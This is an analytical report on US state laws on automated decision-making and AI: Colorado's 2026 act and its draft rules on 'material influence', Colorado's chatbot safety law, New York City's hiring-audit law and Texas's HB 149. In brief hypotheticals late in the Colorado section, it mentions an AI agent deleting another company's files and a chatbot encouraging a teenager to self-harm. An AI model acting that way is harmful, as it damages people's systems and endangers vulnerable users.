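The 2026 replacement omits legal services, the eighth area in the 2024 act. Law firms therefore don't have to give notice under the new act when they use software to decide which clients to accept.

Some of the other domains are narrower than they look. Employment means work that "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship", so the law probably doesn't cover a delivery company that uses an algorithm to drop a driver who is genuinely an independent contractor. Housing now means the lease or purchase of residential real estate, which may not include a bed in a private homeless shelter.

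Health care is the largest domain that the act covers and then mostly exempts. Except for employment decisions, the act's main duties do not apply to "covered entities" under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. Covered entities include most hospitals, doctors and health plans. They must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and must make fuller disclosures when software helps decide who gets financial assistance. A health-care provider qualifies for the exemption only if it operates from a location in Colorado, so a telehealth company based elsewhere may have heavier duties than a Denver hospital. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate insurance statute on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business, much as they did under the 2024 act.

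The second part of the definition covers prices and other terms. A higher price counts only if it is "reasonably likely to materially limit, delay, effectively deny, or otherwise fundamentally alter" a person's access. If software added $20 to a tenant's monthly rent, the attorney general would struggle to meet that test. The attorney general would have a stronger case if the software required an extra month's rent as a deposit, especially from someone who could not pay it.

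Pay is harder to classify because "compensation" appears in both parts. A decision about a worker's wage seems to count automatically under the first part, but under the second it counts only if it seriously affects access. The attorney general would presumably rely on the first part, and an employer would argue that the second should control because it specifically addresses differences in pay.

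### What the exclusions remove

Under the 2024 act, it was arguable whether an advertising algorithm that never showed a rental listing to older people affected their housing. The 2026 act settles this by excluding advertising and marketing, along with product recommendations, search and content moderation. The search exclusion could lead to disputes over software that searches candidate databases for recruiters and often returns a ranked list. A vendor could call this search, while the attorney general would answer that choosing whom to interview is selection for employment, which the definition expressly covers.

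The act also excludes activities related to cybersecurity, system reliability and fraud prevention. If a bank's software wrongly flags a customer's payments as fraudulent and the bank closes the account, the customer loses a financial service, but the bank may owe no explanation or review. One reason for the exclusion is that a detailed explanation could teach a fraudster how to avoid detection, but the exclusion also removes protection from customers who did nothing wrong.

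Drafters also changed how this exclusion treats facial recognition. In March 2026 the AI Policy Working Group published a proposed bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*. It put fraud prevention and sanctions compliance in one clause and kept facial recognition out of the exclusion unless its sole purpose was to confirm a person's identity. The act splits that clause into three, and the limit on facial recognition now appears only in the one on economic sanctions. A store-card lender that used facial recognition to guess which applicants were fraudsters could therefore claim the exclusion under the act, but probably not under the draft. The drafters may have split the clause only to tidy the text.

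Two overlapping exclusions apply to summarizing tools. One exempts the use of ADMT to summarize or organize information for human review, but only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. The other excludes from the definition of ADMT any tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review, without that condition. An AI summary that omits a candidate's best reference can change who gets the job without ranking anyone. The 2024 act would probably have covered that summary, but the employer has a good argument that the 2026 act does not.

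### Does a landlord's intention defeat the exemption?

The most important exclusion for general-purpose models covers technology that communicates with consumers in natural language. Such a tool is not ADMT if it meets two conditions. An acceptable use policy must prohibit the use of its output in a consequential decision. The tool also must not be contracted for, advertised, marketed or configured for such a decision, or "intended by a person to be used" in one.

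ZwillGen concludes that most general-purpose chatbots will fall outside the act if companies configure and govern them properly. Reed Smith (2026) likewise describes the exemption in terms of how a company markets and contracts for the tool. Both readings focus on the supplier, but the act's text refers to "a person", which includes a landlord who asks an assistant to rank tenants and intends to use the answer in a housing decision.

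The rest of the act gives some support to this literal reading. Its liability rules refer to uses intended or marketed "by the developer", so the drafters knew how to limit a phrase to the developer. The working group's March draft required only that the technology be "intended to be used" in a consequential decision. The words "by a person" first appear in the bill introduced on May 1, and a court might assume the drafters added them for a reason.

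There are also good arguments against letting any user's intention cancel the exemption. The exemption would then disappear almost every time someone used a chatbot for a consequential decision, and would protect little beyond uses that the act didn't cover anyway. The condition about a use policy would also become nearly pointless, because the people who broke the policy would be the ones whose intentions cancelled the exemption. Courts often read a general word in light of its neighbors, and the neighbors here, contracting, advertising and marketing, are things a supplier does. The added words may also be only a drafter's habit. The introduced bill changed a tool "used solely to summarize" into a tool "used by an individual solely to summarize", which suggests someone was going through the draft naming the actors.

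A court could take a middle position by distinguishing a business that sets up an assistant for tenant screening from an employee who pastes in applications once. A landlord who writes standing instructions for comparing tenants has "configured" the tool for that use in the ordinary sense of the word. In the employee's case, the text supports the attorney general's reading slightly better than the supplier's, but the purpose of the exemption favors the supplier's. No court has decided the question.

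Whether the exemption applies matters mainly for the landlord and the tenants. If it applies, the assistant is not ADMT, so the landlord is not a deployer and the tenants get no notice or right of review under the act. If it does not apply, the landlord must give them notice and a right of review, however few employees the business has, because the 2026 act does not exempt small businesses.

### The developer controls most of its own duties

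The assistant's developer would probably have no disclosure duties in either case. Developers of covered ADMT must describe its intended uses, training data, limitations and known risks to deployers, and notify them of important updates. These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured, sold or contracted for the technology to influence consequential decisions.

A developer's knowledge of how customers use its model matters only when that use is "consistent with the intended and contracted uses". Suppose two companies sell the same language model. One advertises it to property managers for screening tenants, and the other sells it as an office assistant under a contract that forbids consequential decisions. If landlords use both products to rank tenants, only the first company owes its customers documentation, even if the second knows what its customers are doing.

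The March draft was a little stricter. It required developers to keep records if they created a system with the "reasonable expectation" that someone might use it for consequential decisions. A company with millions of business users could hardly deny having that expectation. The introduced bill replaced the phrase with a test of whether the system was intended, marketed or contracted for that use, and the final act kept that test.

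ZwillGen therefore advises developers of general-purpose systems to state in their marketing and contracts that the systems are not for consequential decisions. This disclaimer may fail if, for example, the company's website also features a landlord praising how the system ranks tenants, because the attorney general can cite that page as advertising for that use. But a company whose marketing is consistent with its disclaimer can keep its system outside the developer duties with little effort and without changing what the system can do.

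Duties can also move down the supply chain to the business that chose how a model is used. If a startup turns a general model into a tenant-screening product, the startup becomes a developer, and the duties no longer fall on the original company if it had no part in the new purpose. But the startup may know little about how the model was trained, and the act requires it to describe the training data only "to the extent known".

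### Discrimination claims and the division of fault

Victims of discrimination must now rely on other laws, chiefly the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. The 2026 act confirms that developers and deployers can both be liable under those laws for a decision materially influenced by covered automated decision-making technology. It directs courts to divide the fault between them.

If a court awarded a rejected applicant $100,000 and found the vendor 60% at fault and the employer 40%, the vendor would owe $60,000 and the employer $40,000. The act does not create joint and several liability, which would let the applicant collect the full amount from either company. Unless existing law provides for that liability, the applicant might never collect the $60,000 if the vendor went bankrupt.

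Under this section, a developer is liable only if the deployer used the technology in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. A developer that forbids the use of its technology for tenant screening therefore has a defense as well as an exemption from paperwork. The deployer can still be liable.

The act also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Without that rule, a large vendor could require small employers to cover the vendor's legal losses, and the act's division of fault would have little effect. The rule has an exception for developers that complied with their documentation duties and did not intend or contract for the use in question.

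How well the replacement protects people compared with the 2024 duty of care depends on who can find out about the discrimination. A rejected applicant will learn that an employer used a tool and can ask who made it, which is more than most applicants know today. But to show disparate impact, the applicant would need data on many other people, which nobody is required to compile.

### What each side gained and gave up

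Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* describes the bill as enacting "many of" the working group's recommendations. The definitions changed less between March and May than some of the surrounding provisions. The bill introduced in the Colorado General Assembly gave companies less time to fix violations and strengthened the right to human review.

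| Provision | Working group's draft, March | Introduced bill, May 1 | Final act, May 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational tools | exempt if not "intended to be used" in a consequential decision | exempt if not "intended by a person to be used" in one | as introduced |
| Developer's records | "reasonable expectation" of such use is enough | depends on intended, marketed or contracted use | as introduced |
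| Human review | consumer may request it | deployer must provide it on request, where commercially reasonable | as introduced |
| Time to cure a violation | 90 days, with no end date | 60 days, until 2030 | as introduced |
| Law a developer must have helped to violate | "existing law" | "other law" | "existing law" |
| Start of deployers' duties | January 1, 2027 | no delayed date | January 1, 2027 |

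The return to "existing law" could matter if Colorado passes a new civil-rights statute. A developer might argue that the statute cannot support a claim because it was not "existing" in 2026. A court could just as reasonably read the phrase to mean any law outside the act.

Senator Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun that "everybody lost and everybody won." Technology companies got rid of the duty of care and the reports to the attorney general. Kim Brown Wilmsen, board chair of the Colorado Technology Association, called the bill "more workable than 205", according to The Sum & Substance. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) records that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments at the Senate hearing on May 5, but The Sum & Substance reports that the chamber supported the bill by the end.

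Advocacy groups were divided over the bill. The ACLU of Colorado testified in favor, while Consumer Reports and the worker-rights group Towards Justice asked for changes. Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation, objected to the loss of discrimination analyses but conceded, "This may be the best we can do right now." The AFL-CIO and others also asked the sponsors to drop the 60-day cure period, but it stayed in the act. The attorney general can skip that period if a company violated the act knowingly or repeatedly, or if a cure isn't possible.

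Representative Javier Mabrey voted for the bill but wanted people to be able to sue companies themselves. Reed Smith reports that witnesses on May 5 asked for the same thing because the attorney general's office has limited resources. The act's budget supports their concern, giving the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year on the assumption that enforcement and rulemaking will need 0.4 of a full-time employee. ZwillGen says penalties can reach $20,000 for each affected consumer. A single case could therefore be worth far more than the budget, but the department needs staff time to bring it.

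### The test harms under the 2026 act

The hiring tool that ranks older applicants lower is covered ADMT because ranking is one of the act's examples of material influence. The vendor must document the tool, and the employer must notify applicants, explain rejections and offer human review. If both companies do this, they have complied with the act even though the tool still disadvantages older people, so the attorney general could not use the act to make them fix it. An applicant could sue under civil-rights law, and the vendor could not avoid its share of the fault by arguing that the employer made the final decision.

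Whether the 2026 replacement covers the landlord's tenant ranking depends on the disputed words "by a person". The 2024 act covered the ranking more clearly, regardless of the developer's terms.

The 2026 replacement still does not cover an AI agent that damages another company's computers. Deleting files is an "action", but it isn't about a consumer, and the agent may not have processed any personal data. If the computers belonged to a clinic and patients lost their appointments, the attorney general would have a somewhat better argument than under the 2024 act, because the new wording covers actions that relate to the provision of health care and does not require discrimination. The exclusions for "routine scheduling" and system reliability would still be obstacles. Even if the argument succeeded, the law would require only notices and reviews for the patients and would not require anyone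 to prevent the damage.

The act does not apply when a frontier model helps a user work towards a biological weapon or a companion chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, because neither case involves a decision about a consumer. Colorado's legislators dealt with the chatbot harm in a different statute.

### A separate law for companion chatbots

Polis signed House Bill 26-1263, the Chatbot Safety Act, on May 29, 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law (2026). Murray reports in *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids* that the law followed concern about the role of chatbots in several suicides by young people. California had passed its own companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, in 2025.

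Whether the Colorado law applies depends on the type of product and, for many duties, on the user's age. It can apply even if nobody makes a decision about the user. The introduced text published by the Colorado General Assembly defined a *conversational artificial intelligence service* as an AI system that is open to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". This definition fits a companion chatbot exactly, but it can also cover a general-purpose assistant, regardless of its terms of use on jobs or housing.

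Operators of these services must estimate users' ages, disclose that the service is AI, and have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* adds that operators must protect teenagers from sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence, and may not present a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking* (2026) notes that operators also may not use rewards to keep minors engaged. These duties begin on January 1, 2027, and annual reports to the attorney general begin that July.

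This law exempts services limited to a narrow topic, tools designed and marketed mainly for business use, and video-game characters that talk only about the game. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* also proposed exempting certain features inside other software if they were not designed to simulate emotional companionship. Under such wording, a homework app's tutor could be exempt even if a lonely student came to treat it as a friend, because the exemption would depend on what the company designed the feature to do.

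In the teenager's case, the fifth test harm, the attorney general would not have to prove discrimination or a consequential decision. An operator with no crisis protocol would violate the law even if no one had been hurt. The case is less certain if the operator had a reasonable protocol and the chatbot encouraged self-harm anyway. The attorney general might then rely on the ban on simulated emotional dependence, and weeks of intimate conversation could help prove a violation. Murray reports that some advocates of tighter regulation thought the final version did not go far enough.

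## When a tool counts as influencing a decision

Many employers and lenders that use software to judge people also have an employee review the result before acting on it. Colorado's 2026 act covers these decisions only if the software's output materially influences them. If it doesn't, the act doesn't entitle a rejected applicant to notice, an explanation or a review, and the applicant may never learn that software was used. The business is usually the first to decide whether the output materially influenced its decision.

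### The statutory test

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) describes a two-part test. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning one that is not too small to matter, and it must affect the outcome. The act lists ways an output can do this, including ranking, scoring, recommending and "otherwise meaningfully altering how a Consequential Decision is made".

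The second part can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, the attorney general would have to show that a different output would have led to a different result. That would be impossible for a loan applicant who was too young to sign a contract, because the bank would have refused the loan whatever the score. But the list refers to altering *how* someone makes a decision, and the word "otherwise" implies that scoring and ranking are themselves ways of altering it. On that reading, a score that shaped the reviewer's work could be enough even if the bank would have refused the loan anyway.

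Before the state had drafted any rules, trade groups wanted a higher threshold. In July, SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, complained that the act leaves "non-de minimis" undefined and does not distinguish a fully automated process from one that involves a person. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, called the threshold "significantly lower" than California's, which requires technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Three advocacy groups, EPIC, CFA and Fairplay, supported the statutory wording and asked the state in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) to make clear that a human "rubber stamp" does not take a decision outside the law.

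The attorney general may clarify what counts as material influence with presumptions, examples and "objective indicators", but does not have to. The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights before January 1, 2027. If the final rules left out material influence, courts would have only the two-part test to apply.

### Two proposed standards

The department filed draft rules on August 11, 2026, and asked the public to choose between two definitions. Both contain the same presumption. It can arise when a tool narrows the options, sets a threshold, or produces an inference such as a score, rank or recommendation. Three conditions must also hold:

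1. The output is about the person whom the decision concerns.
2. The decision-maker reviews the output before or while deciding, or someone uses it to screen what the decision-maker sees.
3. The output is consistent with the outcome.

Once these conditions hold, the business has to produce evidence that the output did not materially influence the decision. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what a recruiter was thinking. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* concludes that the description fits most résumé-ranking software and that the presumption would apply to a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list.

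Both versions define an inference to include any opinion or characterization by the tool. The draft repeats the act's exclusion for tools used solely to summarize or organize information, but a summary that calls a candidate "unfocused" contains a characterization. The attorney general could therefore argue that the tool did more than summarize.

The two standards differ in what makes an output de minimis and in how a business can rebut the presumption.

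| Question | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When is an output de minimis? | Its impact is only trifling, trivial or incidental | It is not a substantial factor |
| What if other factors mattered more? | That alone does not make the output de minimis | The output may be de minimis if their role was significantly larger |
| What should the state consider? | Did the person review the output before deciding? Does the decision match it? Did the person see the primary evidence? Was the person's judgment independent? | Did the person analyze other information? Was the output's role significantly smaller? Does the other information fit the outcome? Does the person understand the subject? Could the person make or change the decision? |
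| What evidence can rebut the presumption? | A judgment recorded before the person saw the output; a decision-maker who never viewed it; a decision that went against it; a documented and consistently applied cut-off; other persuasive evidence of independence | An independent review of substantial other information; an outcome consistent with that information; authority to decide; the understanding needed to do so |

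Standard 1 is closer to the ordinary meaning of "de minimis". Under it, if a manager relies mostly on interviews and a little on an AI score, the score still counts unless its effect was trivial. Under Standard 2, the manager could call the score de minimis because the interviews played a significantly larger role. Standard 2 therefore excludes outputs that matter to a decision but are not substantial.

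A court could find that Standard 2 narrows the act too far, because the act excludes only de minimis factors. The department could reply that the legislature expressly authorized it to clarify the term, and that an output must also affect the outcome, which suggests more than a marginal role. Neither argument is clearly stronger.

Standard 2 also brings back the phrase "substantial factor" from the 2024 act, but the notice does not define it. The 2024 definition was broad enough to cover many minor outputs. The phrase presumably has a narrower meaning in Standard 2, since the standard compares the size of the output's role with that of the other factors.

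Standard 2 is probably easier for a business to satisfy in practice, although its list of rebuttal evidence looks stricter because it joins the four items with "and" where Standard 1 uses "or". Two of Standard 1's items, not viewing the output and deciding against it, mostly describe cases in which the presumption would not have arisen. Its other items call for evidence that the judgment came from elsewhere. Two of Standard 2's items concern the reviewer's authority and knowledge, which an employer can document once, in a job description and a training record, and then cite for thousands of decisions. Byte Back also expected that businesses could more easily keep their tools outside the act under Standard 2.

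### A recruiter who agrees with the score

Suppose a recruiter opens an application and sees an AI score of 41 out of 100. The recruiter reads the CV for two minutes, agrees with the score and rejects the applicant. The presumption arises under both standards because the score is about the applicant, the recruiter saw it before deciding, and a low score is consistent with a rejection.

Under Standard 1, the employer would have trouble rebutting it. The recruiter did see the primary evidence, which helps the employer, but also saw the score before deciding, and the decision matched it. The employer would still have to show that the recruiter's judgment was independent, and two minutes of silent reading leaves no evidence of that. Nobody recorded a view beforehand, and the employer can't point to a fixed rule, such as rejecting everyone without a required license, so the act would probably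 apply.

Under Standard 2, the employer has a much better case. It can argue that a CV is substantial information, that the recruiter reviewed it independently, and that its contents fit a rejection. The recruiter knows the job and was free to ignore the score. The attorney general could answer that two minutes is too short for a real review, or that nobody reads a CV independently after seeing a score of 41. But Standard 2 sets no minimum review time and does not require the recruiter to read the CV before seeing the score.

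Requiring the other information to fit the outcome does little to help the applicant here. A CV that shows good experience and a two-year gap could support either an interview or a rejection. Even if the low score made the recruiter dwell on the gap, the employer could still show that the CV supported the rejection.

That requirement works better when the other evidence is numerical. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft includes an example of an employer that weights an AI score equally with its interviewers' scores. Suppose four interviewers each give a candidate 72, the AI gives 60, and the pass mark is 70. The average is 69.6, so the candidate fails. The employer might call the AI score de minimis because the interviewers together had four times its weight. But the interviewers' scores alone would have passed the candidate, so they do not fit the outcome, and the employer's rebuttal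 should fail.

If each interviewer had given 69 instead, the candidate would have failed with or without the AI. The employer could then probably rebut the presumption under Standard 2. It might still fall within the act under Standard 1, since a fifth of the total weight is more than trivial, but it could argue that the AI's score did not affect the outcome.

An employer could settle much of the dispute over the recruiter with little effort by having recruiters record a provisional decision before they see the software's score. Standard 1 expressly recognizes that evidence. The records would also show how often the score changes a recruiter's mind. Employers have less reason to keep them under Standard 2, because they can rely on the CV and the recruiter's authority.

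### The October draft

The department issued an interim draft on October 6, 2026. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a letter for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reports that the department chose Standard 2. The department kept the presumption, including the condition that the output be "consistent with the outcome". A business can rebut the presumption with consistently applied hard cut-offs, an independent review of substantial information, or other contemporaneous evidence.

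That choice gave industry much of what it had asked for. In its September comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had warned that Standard 1 could cover almost any output that a reviewer happened to agree with. SIFMA also preferred Standard 2 but asked the department to strengthen it by adding that software does not materially influence a decision when it only picks out cases for a person to review. Whether this is harmless depends on what happens to the cases that nobody reviews.

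The addition of hard cut-offs responds to a complaint from lenders. AFSA (2026), their trade association, had pointed out that Standard 2 concentrated on human analysis, while many credit decisions depend on fixed policies, such as those concerning a past bankruptcy or a minimum credit score. Unlike a bankruptcy, which is a fact about the applicant, a credit score is a number that software computes from personal data. A lender that rejects everyone below 620 therefore bases its decisions on an automated output, however consistently it applies the rule. If the final rules accepted any documented cut-off, they could exempt some of the most automated decisions in lending.

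Crenshaw wants to go further and exclude all tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, arguing that such tools exercise no discretion. This conflicts with the act's wording. The definition of ADMT requires computation and personal data but not discretion, and the act gives "constraining" a decision as one example of affecting an outcome.

The Chamber's main remaining objection is to the consistency condition. Crenshaw argues that it "conflates correlation with causation", because it applies even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as the tool. On this argument, the condition also gives businesses less reason to pay for human review, since careful reviewers will often agree with an accurate tool.

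Crenshaw is right that a recruiter's agreement with the score cannot, by itself, show whether the recruiter followed it. But the presumption only decides who has to produce evidence, and the employer knows how its recruiters work. An employer that pays for careful review can rebut the presumption if it keeps notes. Deleting the condition without replacing it would make matters worse for business, because the presumption would then apply even when a recruiter overruled the tool. Crenshaw avoids this by proposing a different standard, based on the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent review. The recruiter in the two-minute CV example would meet most of that standard.

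Advocacy groups thought the draft was too weak. According to EPIC, a privacy research center, its counsel Kara Williams testified at the October 26 hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. In July, EPIC, CFA and Fairplay had asked the state to specify that the law covers using ChatGPT to generate a score for a decision, even though ChatGPT does not typically produce scores. Such a rule would help tenants whose landlord asked a general-purpose assistant to rank them, though the landlord could still invoke the separate exemption for conversational tools.

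Businesses care about the threshold partly because the October draft attaches demanding duties to covered tools. According to Crenshaw, a deployer would have to name the sources of the personal data it used, including particular data brokers and social media companies. It would have to give applicants their final scores on request. It would have fifteen days to list any others that held the relevant data. The Chamber wants deployers to disclose only categories of sources. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also complained about possible conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to comply.

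The October draft kept the January 1, 2027, start date. In a cover letter, the department offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". An employer that misjudged the threshold in good faith might therefore avoid a lawsuit for a while, but Crenshaw notes that such a statement would not bind the attorney general later.

As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have adopted final rules. Until it adopts a different test, the only binding one is in Colorado's statute, under which a tool counts if it is a non-de minimis factor that affects the outcome. Zweifel-Keegan used this test to explain the state's threshold on November 20.

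### Products built on another company's model

A hiring product often contains a language model that another company trained. The August draft calls the product's seller a *midstream developer* if it builds someone else's covered ADMT into its own and supplies the result to a deployer or another developer. The midstream developer must make reasonable efforts to obtain the original developer's documentation and must make that documentation available to its customers. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* says the rule is meant to keep information moving between the companies so that each understands its duties.

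The draft's example is a company that builds an application on third parties' large language models and sells it to customers who add their own data. The company must collect the documentation for any ADMT inside its product, "to the extent possible". It must pass that documentation on if it markets, configures or sells the product to materially influence consequential decisions.

There may be no documentation to collect, because the rule applies to documentation that the original developer created under the act. A language-model company doesn't have to create any if it neither markets its model for consequential decisions nor contracts for that use. The rule would help more when the original developer also sells technology for decisions about people, such as a scoring engine that several hiring products share.

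The August wording has two smaller problems. Read literally, it applies only if the customer "further configures" the product before using it, so an employer that used the product as it came might not benefit. The draft also cites the act's section on deployers' disclosures, presumably by mistake, instead of the section on developers' documentation.

The Colorado Department of Law has found it harder to decide who should carry out a deployer's duties when an outside company runs the tool. Suppose a staffing agency ranks applicants with its own software and an employer hires from the list. The agency knows how the software ranked people, and the employer knows why it chose one of them, so neither has all the evidence on material influence. In August, the department asked whether the employer should remain responsible for every deployer duty, or whether the agency should send some of the disclosures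 because it may be the only one in contact with applicants.

### New York City's hiring law

Colorado has never enforced its test, but New York City has enforced a comparable one since July 2023. The city's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, publish the results and notify candidates.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. This test is close to the "principal basis" wording that Virginia's legislators later used, and narrower than either Colorado standard. If the recruiter's employer gave the score and the CV equal weight, the tool would fall outside the New York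 law. The AI score that counted equally with four interviewers' scores would probably fall outside it too, although a rejected candidate could argue that the employer had used it to overrule them.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from only 4.6% of the employers and notices from 3.3%. Because employers have so much discretion over whether their tools fall within the law, Wright and colleagues did not count a missing report as a violation and called this result "null compliance".

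Nearly all the audits that researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8, the benchmark in the four-fifths rule. The tools may have been fair by that measure, but employers with worse results may also have stopped using their tools, or concluded that the law did not apply to them and published nothing. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When auditors called the city's 311 helpline to test the process, staff misrouted three-quarters of the calls. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

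The department found one case and the auditors found 17 when they applied the same law to the same companies. The law's wording cannot explain that gap, which is good evidence of weak enforcement. But the auditors found only "potential" violations, and to confirm one they would have needed to know how much weight the employer gave its tool. The comptroller's audit therefore does not show that the definition works well, or that employers would have published many more audits if the city had enforced the law properly.

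The study by Wright and colleagues can't separate the effect of narrow wording from that of weak enforcement either, since it counted only what employers had published. To measure how much the wording matters, researchers would need internal records showing which tools each employer had and how its recruiters used them. The sample would have to include employers that published nothing.

Colorado's proposed presumption, which New York's rules lack, would address part of this problem. If the attorney general could show that a recruiter saw a score and made a decision consistent with it, the employer would have to produce evidence that the score did not affect the decision. But the attorney general would first have to find out that the employer had a tool, and an employer that has decided its tool is not covered will not have told applicants about it.

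## Texas and the move from risk to intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, House Bill 149, took effect on January 1, 2026. It bans people from building or using AI for certain harmful purposes in any area of life, and the attorney general usually has to prove the purpose. Because the law applies whether or not AI influenced a decision, Texas has no equivalent of Colorado's dispute over how much influence a tool had. The act's sponsor, Republican Representative Giovanni Capriglione, had started with a very different bill.

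### The first bill

Capriglione's *H.B. No. 1709*, filed in December 2024, largely followed the Colorado model. It defined a high-risk system as "any artificial intelligence system that is a substantial factor to a consequential decision". A consequential decision was one with a "material, legal, or similarly significant, effect" on whether, or on what terms, a consumer could get any of thirteen listed things. Algorithmic discrimination occurred when a deployed system "creates an unlawful discrimination of a protected classification". Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care against foreseeable risks of such discrimination, and deployers had to write yearly impact assessments.

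The list was longer than Colorado's and included sentencing, utilities, transportation and voting. But the bill covered fewer systems within each area, because a factor was "substantial" only if it carried more weight than any other factor in the decision. If an employer gave an AI score and an interview equal weight, the tool was not high-risk. The bill also exempted small businesses. Like Virginia's privacy statute, it listed employment but excluded anyone acting in an "employment context" from its definition of a consumer, so it may not have protected job applicants.

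A separate part of the bill banned some systems outright. Several of these bans depended on what a system did or could do. One covered any system "capable of producing" child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Read literally, that ban might have outlawed many general-purpose image generators.

| Element | HB 1709, as filed | HB 149, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system | a substantial factor in a consequential decision | term dropped |
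| Consequential decision | thirteen listed areas | term dropped |
| Algorithmic discrimination | AI "creates" unlawful discrimination | term dropped; ban on AI intended to discriminate unlawfully |
| Manipulation | "the objective or the effect" of distorting behavior harmfully | "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" harm or crime |
| Unlawful sexual images | system is "capable of producing" them | "sole intent" of producing them or helping to |
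| Social scoring | banned for everyone | banned for government |
| Small businesses | exempt | covered |
| Attorney general may investigate | with reasonable cause to suspect a violation | after a complaint through the state's website |

### Why Capriglione rewrote it

The technology industry called the first bill too broad and burdensome, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025). Free-market and libertarian groups attacked it as a "blue-state model that hampers innovation", as Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas* reports. Their criticism gained force after President Trump took office in January 2025 with a more hands-off approach to AI. Capriglione defended the bill in February, citing algorithmic bias and censorship as reasons to demand accountability. On March 14 he filed HB 149, which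 contained no high-risk category but included an intent test for discrimination. *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* attributes the change to fellow Republicans who "felt the weather change".

Capriglione later gave the IAPP a more principled explanation. He said that Colorado regulated high-risk uses of AI, while Texas wanted to prevent and respond to harms caused by misuse, without being "overburdensome". Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, suggested to the IAPP that legislators may also have scaled the bill back to persuade Congress not to block state AI laws. If Capriglione is right that he filed the bill before Congress proposed its moratorium, that motive can't explain the main change, but it could help explain later cuts. For example, the March version still let consumers appeal AI decisions that harmed their health, welfare, safety or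 fundamental rights, but the enacted text does not.

Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute, who had criticized the first bill, called the rewrite "a sensible course correction". David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a research institute in Austin, told The Texas Tribune that it gave industry clear rules and "protection against a litigious hellscape". Another opponent of regulation, Texas Policy Research, was not satisfied. Its *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149* repeats the group's advice to vote against even the narrower bill unless legislators amended it substantially.

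Consumer and digital-rights advocates wanted more protection. In Consumer Reports' *Statement on the unveiling of a draft Texas artificial intelligence bill*, Grace Gedye praised the original proposal for addressing algorithmic discrimination. Kevin Welch, president of the digital-rights group EFF-Austin, liked HB 149's focus on "real harms" but objected that people could not sue under it. Without private lawsuits, Welch said, such laws often amount to "a lot of nice words and sentiments".

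The rewrite is poorly suited to the problem legislators said they were addressing. The statement of intent in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) cites testimony that unchecked AI systems may "inadvertently" compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make erroneous decisions. A company that does any of these things inadvertently will rarely violate the enacted prohibitions. The Senate nevertheless passed the bill 31–0, and the House approved the final version 121–17.

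### What private companies may not do

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* contains four prohibitions that apply to private companies and require some form of intent.

The first ban, on manipulation, prohibits building or using AI in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to hurt themselves, hurt others or commit crimes. It applies even if nobody has been hurt, but only if the AI was built or used with that aim.

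The Texas act prohibits anyone from developing or deploying AI with the "sole intent" of impairing someone's rights under the US Constitution. This ban adds few new limits for most businesses, because most constitutional rights restrict only governments, and the act states that the ban does not expand those rights. The word "sole" narrows the ban further. A company that built a tool partly to suppress a group's speech and partly to remove spam could argue that the ban does not apply because it had two intentions.

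The third prohibits AI developed or deployed "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". Protected classes include race, sex, age, religion and disability. Insurers subject to insurance laws on unfair practices are exempt when they provide insurance services. A federally insured bank counts as compliant if it follows federal and state banking laws.

Fisher Phillips points out that Texas law already prohibited intentional discrimination. The act extends that prohibition beyond the employer or landlord who uses a system to whoever develops it. A vendor that deliberately built a screening tool to reject Muslim applicants could be liable even if it was not the employer. Before a customer used the tool, the attorney general could seek an injunction but not a penalty.

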